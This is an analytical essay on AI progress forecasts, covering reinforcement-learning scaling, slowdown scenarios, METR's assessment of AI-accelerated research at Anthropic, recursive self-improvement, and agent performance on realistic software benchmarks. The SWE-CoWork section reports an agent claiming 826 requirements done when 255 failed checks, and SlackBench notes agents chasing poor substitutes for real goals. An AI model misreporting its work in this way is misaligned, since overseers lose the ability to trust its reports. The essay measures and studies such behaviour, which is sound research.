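The evidence for the slope is thin because it comes mostly from one company and one kind of test, and the slope could change if developers found more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also disputes the conclusion about running costs. Harder tasks often take more steps for people as well as AI, and the price of any fixed level of capability falls fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a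 year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

No one knows what share of training computation should go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million adjustable numbers to 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so these results are weak evidence of the best share for them. If the best share levels off well below 100%, the computation used for reinforcement learning can eventually grow only about as fast as total training computation.

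*METR Time Horizons* used this argument to make a forecast. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027 as reinforcement learning became a sizeable part of spending. In one of its scenarios, horizons were again doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. One reader saw an early sign of this slowdown in the 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their earlier growth rate after o3.

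The 2026 measurements instead showed faster progress. According to METR's November figures, time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's study of Anthropic gives more direct evidence, because METR had access to internal data on training computation and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the reason. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

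*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. This period makes the comparison a good test because it covers most of the time when reinforcement learning was supposedly providing its one-off boost. If the boost had run out and nothing had replaced it, Anthropic's pace should have fallen.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Reinforcement learning also works best on well-defined tasks.

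The slowdown forecast for 2026 did not happen, but Ord may still be right about the costs. Returns to reinforcement learning could be shrinking while help from AI more than makes up for it. Epoch AI could not separate the causes of the original speed-up, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. *METR Time Horizons* did not expect a full return to the old pace until 2027, so that part of its forecast could still come true.

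### How much a slowdown would delay

Suppose effective compute keeps growing at its present rate of tenfold a year until January 2028, then doubles only half as often. Annual growth would fall to the square root of ten, or about 3.2x. A capability that needs 100 times the effective compute of January 2028 would then arrive in January 2032, instead of January 2030 at the present rate.

In general, if growth continues at a fraction *r* of its present rate,

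$$\text{new date} = 2028 + \frac{\text{old date} - 2028}{r}$$

If progress slows to half its earlier rate from January 2028, a capability originally expected after that date is delayed by the time between January 2028 and the original date. Capabilities expected by the end of 2027 aren't delayed.

Growth in effective compute could realistically fall to half its present rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve twofold a year and training computation grows fivefold, effective compute grows tenfold. If spending then stops growing, better chips still provide 1.49x a year and algorithms 2x, or about 3x together, which is roughly half the present rate. If spending keeps growing but chip supply becomes the limit, computation grows 2.5x and algorithms improve 2x, so effective compute grows fivefold, or 70% of the present rate. In the worst of these cases, spending stops growing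 and algorithms slow down in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, and growth falls to about a quarter of its present rate.

| Date at the present rate | Chip supply is the limit (70%) | Spending stops growing (50%) | Algorithms slow too (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2028 | September 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| January 2029 | June 2029 | January 2030 | January 2032 |
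| January 2030 | November 2030 | January 2032 | January 2036 |
| January 2031 | April 2032 | January 2034 | January 2040 |

A work-year time horizon, which METR's latest trend reaches around July 2028, would arrive before 2031 in every column. A capability due in January 2030 could slip by anything from ten months to six years. This helps explain why forecasts have such long tails: anything that doesn't arrive before the inputs slow down may take much longer. (The table shouldn't be applied to forecasts such as Kwa's, which already include a slowdown.)

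### Deliberate slowdown

Companies and governments could also slow development on purpose. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

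In November, Amodei proposed requiring frontier developers to assess risks and admit outside testers, and letting the government block dangerous training runs. Under his plan, a company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once they have shown their safeguards are adequate.

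These plans would delay milestones by very different amounts. If a milestone is three much stronger models away, Amodei's waiting period adds six to nine months, or less if other research continues during the wait. A limit on capability or a blocked training run would last until somebody is satisfied that it is safe to continue, however long that takes.

The US government has already intervened in releases of AI models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal analysis site Lawfare described the outcome as effectively a licensing system.

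Controls of this kind delay the public's access to new models more than the companies' own. The Automated Coder milestone concerns a developer's own engineers, so a company could reach it with a model it wasn't allowed to sell. Measurements of public models would lag, however. If every release came a month late, METR's trend line would shift a month later without changing slope, but if the delays kept growing, progress would appear to slow.

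Because the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave deliberate slowdowns out, its dates are conditional. To get a plain prediction, a reader has to add the chance that somebody holds development back. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2029 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The overall chance is then

$$0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 38\%$$

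The conditional forecast has a median of the end of 2029. The unconditional forecast has a later median, and how much later depends on a political judgement that the published dates don't include.

The two judgements also affect each other. Rapid progress gives governments and companies more reason to intervene, so a slowdown is probably more likely in futures where the milestone would otherwise come early. Moving every date back by the same number of months would not account for this.

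## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

Slower growth in chips and spending would matter less if AI could make up for it by improving itself. AI companies already use their models to write code, set up experiments and repair failed training runs. That helps them build better models, which then help build the next ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a five-year forecast depends heavily on how strong it is.

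### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Better AI makes research faster, but every improvement also uses up an easy idea, so the next one takes more work. Suppose researchers have just doubled the efficiency of their algorithms. Let *a* be the factor by which the better AI speeds up their research, and *d* the factor by which the work needed for another doubling has grown. Then

$$\text{length of next doubling} = \text{length of last doubling} \times \frac{d}{a}$$

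Progress accelerates if *a* is larger than *d*, because each doubling takes less time than the last. If *a* is smaller, each doubling takes longer and the loop fades. This can happen even when AI helps researchers a great deal, if good ideas run out faster than AI's help increases.

In the table, the first doubling takes six months and each one needs 50% more work than the one before (*d* = 1.5).

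| Doubling | Research speeds up 1.8x each time | Research speeds up 1.2x each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 5 months | 7.5 months |
| 3rd | 4.2 months | 9.4 months |
| 4th | 3.5 months | 11.7 months |
| 5th | 2.9 months | 14.6 months |
| All five | 21.5 months | 49 months |

At 1.8x, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. In practice, something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would prevent this. In the simple model Thomas Kwa built for METR, *d* is about 1.4 if the diminishing-returns parameter is 0.5, and nearly 1.9 if it is 0.9. Nobody has a good measurement of *a*.

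The table holds staff and chips constant. If both keep growing at a steady rate, a fading loop doesn't bring progress to a halt, or even back to its old pace. It settles at

$$\text{pace relative to no AI help} = \frac{1}{1 - \ln a / \ln d}$$

With *a* at 1.2 and *d* at 1.5, that is 1.8x. AI could therefore nearly double a company's pace and then provide no further acceleration. A measured doubling of the pace could come from a runaway loop or from one that has almost finished speeding up.

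### Why faster coding need not mean equally fast research

A ten-day research project might involve four days of coding, four days of waiting for experiments to run and two days of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI made the coding ten times as fast, the project would take 6.4 days, a speed-up of about 1.6x. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take six days, a speed-up of about 1.7x.

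Researchers can do better than this by trying more ideas at once. According to Brinsa, a researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, and that they now try far more. But more experiments need more chips, and the developers have few to spare. In August, new security rules made it harder for OpenAI's researchers to experiment on its Astra models. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips assigned to those models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

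OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It also expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

### Code, agents and experiments

Code is the easiest thing for a company to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In an October securities filing, the company put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level and reported that Claude had written over 90% of the code contributed in September. The two comparisons use different base periods, but the increase over one summer is still very large, and nobody claims that Anthropic's research became several times faster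 between June and September.

The code figures are still some evidence of how much AI helps researchers. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so if each doubling made a researcher only 26% more productive, the researcher would end up twice as productive.

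Anthropic also has each new model try to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

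A more ambitious measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz reports that Todd, extrapolating from such data, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and people still supervised the work. The research Claude led also might not include the parts that determine how good the next model is.

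Researchers at OpenAI, where agents now work about three times as many hours as people, are running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company started counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had also grown a lot, so AI explains only part of the increase. Researchers also ask for technical help less often on one of the main internal channels. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team has dropped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements.

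*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up by OpenAI in November, added a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for the company's own models to its list of research outputs, alongside code and experiments. A capability score is better to track because it at least measures the models that the research produces, whereas a company can run twice as many experiments and learn little from them.

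### What staff say about their own speed

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12x, up from 4x in April. The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey. METR judged that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

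"Four times as productive" has no obvious meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition. Under it, AI gives a 4x uplift if the company would be as happy with its current AI help as with no AI help and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post's author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

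Survey respondents probably have a looser meaning in mind. If an engineer uses AI to build a chart viewer in one hour instead of eight, that job went eight times as fast. But without AI the engineer might never have built it, in which case AI saved no time and the company got a chart viewer for an extra hour of work. Enthusiasts' high estimates can also raise the average. The forum user wunan cites an Anthropic system card (the technical report published with a model) in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x.

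### A randomised comparison

An experiment avoids these problems by measuring the work itself. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They randomly assigned each participant to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

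This was a pilot for a method, published as a research note with less review than METR's full papers. A single task also can't represent a research job, and speeding up a script is the kind of work AI does best, because timing the script shows immediately and unambiguously how well it did.

Both groups had AI, so 1.8x measures the gain from switching to a better model, not the total gain from using AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The comparison is still valuable because the feedback loop depends on how much each new generation of models adds. METR counted only active human hours, so the result is little help in estimating how long a project would take if people had to wait for chips.

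### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development overall comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

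The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR fitted one trend to the models up to October 2025 and another to those since, placing each unreleased model at the date when most employees could use it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two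 years before it.

METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, but called this a subjective and substantially uncertain judgement. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times what it was before. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

For now, AI development depends mostly on people. METR's understanding is that AI can't yet, on its own, make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

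Outsiders cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The company told METR that these were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

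The assessment also showed how far a company's public account can lag behind its private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

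METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Reasons to think twofold is too high

The released models' scores jump when Mythos Preview appears, but Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by these models alone, the pace could be the same before and after the jump. A single jump brings later milestones forward once, by a fixed number of months. The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, because their scores continue to climb at the steeper rate. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7x, the figure in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to 1.9x.

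The data are still consistent with a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. With a jump allowed at Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 if the new pace began ten weeks after the model became available, to give researchers time to make use of a better tool. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

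The choice of index matters at least as much. METR's interval for the 1.9x estimate covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1x to 2.9x comes from other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Lewis had warned that the ECI could rank models but not measure how far apart they are, and an estimate of acceleration depends on the size of those gaps.

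Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x, and METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may be catching up.

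Hiring is another possible cause of faster progress. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned it, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows 1.5x to 2x a year. The cause matters because new staff speed up research once, whereas AI that speeds up research also helps build better AI, which can speed it up further.

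Finally, AECI mostly measures tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, or at all.

Given these objections, the published numbers fit a speed-up of 1.5x about as well as 2x. Even the lowest estimate is slightly above 1x, so there is still some acceleration. The case for 2x depends on evidence that METR saw but couldn't publish. METR's staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and some of them had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

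### How fast would the researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training computation. If computation keeps growing as before, all of the extra progress must come from algorithms, which Cotra estimates would have to improve about 2.5x to 3x as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

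Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same chips, labour then has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the uplift needed today is 10x, meaning researchers who think, read and type ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

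The result is close to the 12x from the Slack polls, but two such rough estimates can easily agree by chance. It is also well above the 4x that the Redwood post described as hard to believe in the spring. If 10x is implausible, then either Anthropic's pace has less than doubled, or hiring and other causes contributed more than METR thinks, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes. Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would take an uplift of only about 3x if labour carried four fifths of the weight instead of half, but nearly 100x if it carried a fifth.

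### Why the loop matters so much over five years

The table counts from December 2026 and shows when a milestone would arrive if it needed six more years of progress at the pace Anthropic had before October 2025.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Milestone reached |
|---|---|
| 1x throughout | December 2032 |
| 1.3x throughout | July 2031 |
| 2x throughout | December 2029 |
| 3x throughout | December 2028 |
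| 2x now, with the extra speed halving every year | July 2031 |
| 2x now, with the pace doubling every year | July 2028 |

METR's range of 1.3x to 3x alone shifts the forecast date by more than two and a half years. The last two rows start from the same pace but end three years apart because they differ on whether AI's help grows faster than research gets harder. Changing METR's human task times by a factor of 2.3 moved the dates by only four to eight months. A severe slowdown in computing could shift a forecast as much as the feedback loop can, but its effect would depend partly on how strong the loop is.

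According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps feeding on itself. Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck in chips or data that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. But a fading feedback loop would also produce a year at roughly double the old pace as it settled at a higher speed. To distinguish a fading loop from a compounding one, METR would need to see whether the pace in late 2027 is still about 2x the old pace or has risen to something like 4x.

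Forecasters can also count the same acceleration twice. METR's latest doubling time for task length, 3.6 months, comes from models that AI already helped to build, so halving it because AI has doubled the pace of research would be a mistake. A forecast based on that trend should be adjusted for AI's help only if that help will grow or shrink.

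## Do test results carry over to everyday software work?

METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on well-specified tasks, and METR's time horizons also come mostly from such tasks. A forecast of automated software development also needs an assumption about the rest of the job, where agents do much worse. Forecasters disagree about how large this gap is and whether it is growing.

### What the tests leave out

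METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has goals that no program can score. In its original paper, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, they scored substantially lower when people judged the result as a whole than when automatic tests did.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a typical clean task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The instructions specify which features it can leave out, which version it must match, and that the result must be at least 5,000 times as fast. An engineer is more likely to get a message that a page has been slow since Tuesday. She may remember that a colleague tried to fix it last spring, and she knows somebody will have to maintain whatever she writes.

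*SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark built around workplace chats, documents and code, notes that research and engineering teams rarely keep important context in one place. Agents in its tests often failed to check the whole result, accepted false premises, or kept working towards a poor substitute for the real goal.

Agents have similar trouble when a task involves code stored in several places. *WideSWE* (2026) has 120 real tasks that require matching changes in several repositories (separately stored projects). The best of seven set-ups completed 42.5% of them. Agents missed necessary changes, and sometimes failed to finish changes they had recognised were needed.

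Most tests also end as soon as the code passes, so they can't show what happens when someone changes it later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents make repeated rounds of changes and measures how much the code's structure erodes and how wordy it becomes. Quality problems accumulated over the rounds. The benchmark dates from March, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

### A simulated company

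SWE-CoWork, which TokenWave AI released in November, combines several of these difficulties. According to *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* (Antipov, 2026), the 101 tasks come from real open-source projects in 11 programming languages. An agent has up to eight hours and gets a short description, the code and its history, documents and work chats. It can also question 26 colleagues, all played by another AI model. Some documents describe plans the team has abandoned, and some colleagues know only part of the answer or put off replying.

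To complete a task, an agent had to meet every requirement without breaking anything that already worked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, and none of the other nine models completed more than one. But the two leaders passed about 63% of the tests of new features.

Claude Opus 5.5 went straight to the right colleague 93% of the time but learned only 64% of the requirements that colleagues knew. When a colleague put off answering, it failed to follow up about a third of the time, even with hours left. It reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed the checks.

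Those last figures explain much of the low completion rate. Each task had about eight requirements, and the agent had a 69% chance of getting each one right. If the failures were independent, it would get all eight right about 5% of the time, close to the 8% (seven tasks) it completed. At 95% per requirement, it would complete about two thirds of the tasks. The score could therefore rise very quickly from 8% as accuracy on each requirement improves.

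One further experiment suggests it may not be that easy. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model the full list of requirements at the start. The share of feature tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the number of completed tasks didn't change. Poor communication therefore explains only part of the problem, and the last few failures in a task are probably harder to fix than the average one. (A new employee with eight hours and the same contradictory documents might not finish many of the tasks either.)

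### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which changes to merge into the official code. A change can pass every test and still be unacceptable because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to maintain. A March 2026 note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a review in which maintainers judged changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting some human work.

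FrontierCode includes this judgement in its scoring. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leading open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing realistic problems for projects they maintain. The developers also defined what would make a solution mergeable. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one that would lead a maintainer to refuse the change outright if it weren't met. The other criteria add up to a weighted score.

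Version 2.0, released on October 27, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Several of these criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A failed solution scores zero and a passing one at most 100%, so at least 49% of Fable 5.2's solutions must have met all the blocking criteria.

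A comparison with Terminal-Bench shows that these low scores don't prove messiness is the problem. The figures come from FrontierCode 2.0 and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Scored by | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | automatic tests | 89.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | automatic tests | 57.9% | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | maintainers' criteria | 53.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
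| FrontierCode 2.0 | maintainers' criteria | 42.8% | 23.9% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 and Kimi K3 score about as poorly on the newer Terminal-Bench, which gives exhaustive instructions, as on FrontierCode 2.0. A hard benchmark produces low scores whether or not it is realistic. METR's review is better evidence of whether test results carry over to everyday work, because it judged the same code in two ways.

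FrontierCode may also be stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, and Cognition's checks often found rare cases that the accepted change handled badly. Some human code that maintainers merged would presumably fail. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, but it has little reason to exaggerate agents' shortcomings, and the score of its own SWE-2 fell by more than half between versions.

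### METR's trials with developers

Another way to test whether benchmark results carry over is to measure whether AI helps people finish their own work sooner. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

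That result is now dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the better of those had a time horizon of about an hour. But it showed that a model could do well on benchmarks without helping experts who already knew their code, and that those experts could misjudge even whether AI helped or hurt.

METR repeated the experiment with newer models and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers who expected AI to help refused to take part, or withheld tasks, rather than risk having to work without it.

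This selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. If she submits only the first five, the measured saving is 10%, although AI would save 35% overall. The bias grows as AI improves, because developers have more tasks they are unwilling to do by hand.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If a developer spends an hour switching between three agents, it is unclear how much of that hour each task took. METR now considers the design unreliable and is looking for alternatives, including automatic analysis of coding agents' logs.

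### More code than finished software

Companies can get faster at writing code without finishing much more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this with data from Jellyfish, a service that engineering departments use to track their work. The August version covers 300 million events, including code changes, task records and meetings, at 718 companies. The November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies up to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

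Because companies adopted coding agents at different times, the two Harvard economists could compare the change in output at a company that had just started using them with the change at companies that hadn't started yet. Anything that affects both groups, such as a weak economy, should cancel out. The method is less reliable if companies tend to adopt agents just when they are about to grow or reorganise anyway.

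Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but software output and employment changed less than that gain would imply. With agents, much of the difference came from code review, where a second engineer checks a change before it is added to the codebase. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

A team that writes 100 changes a week and can review 110 will finish at most 10% more when agents double its writing speed. To finish more than that, it has to review faster or produce code that needs less review. AI might eventually do much of the reviewing, so the study is better evidence about the present than about 2031. Still, a forecaster shouldn't treat growth in code as growth in finished software.

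### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

OpenAI has the most detailed public data on real tasks. An AI classifier reviews its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results from the company's November report. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

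Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Agents with a 46% success rate can still be useful when they fail, because a researcher can often rescue the task with a short correction. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports on a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, however, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

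### Naam's 33-fold gap

The futurist Ramez Naam, who had already questioned rapid self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), thinks these data contradict the best-known forecasts. Besides the 33-fold gap for OpenAI and the 41-fold gap for Google at 80% success, he calculates 111-fold and 114-fold gaps for the original *AI 2027* scenario. He argues that the gaps are widening.

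Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. One chart puts the best models' benchmark horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The ratio of 33 is smaller because it uses the benchmark horizon expected for a model with the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works out to 6.6 hours.

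The 6.6-hour figure is more believable than the 26.7-hour one. METR's November horizon was about 40 hours at 50% success. In its original paper, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, which would make the November horizon seven to ten hours at 80%. So 33 is a better estimate of the gap than 133, which is probably too high.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, so two success rates are enough to determine it. The table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands.

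| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the gap exists in OpenAI's own data. The gap is smaller at 50% success, where 40 hours is about 18 times 2.2 hours.

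Whether the gap is growing depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. They diverged because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

But this calculation gives a very unreliable estimate of the 80% horizon, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would still be a little over two hours, but the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, having doubled roughly every six months since March. OpenAI sorts tasks into several bands, and results for the shorter ones would give a better estimate.

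### How well the replies hold up

Part of the gap may come from measuring hours differently. METR counts the time that newcomers to a project need, and on METR's own code they took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, one of its hours equals several of METR's. Adjusting for this would reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. OpenAI describes its figure only as the time a human would take, so the size of this correction is uncertain.

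Researchers also delegate harder work as agents improve. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved, and a constant gap could look like a widening one. In the extreme case, researchers would always choose tasks at the edge of what agents can do, and the success rate would never rise.

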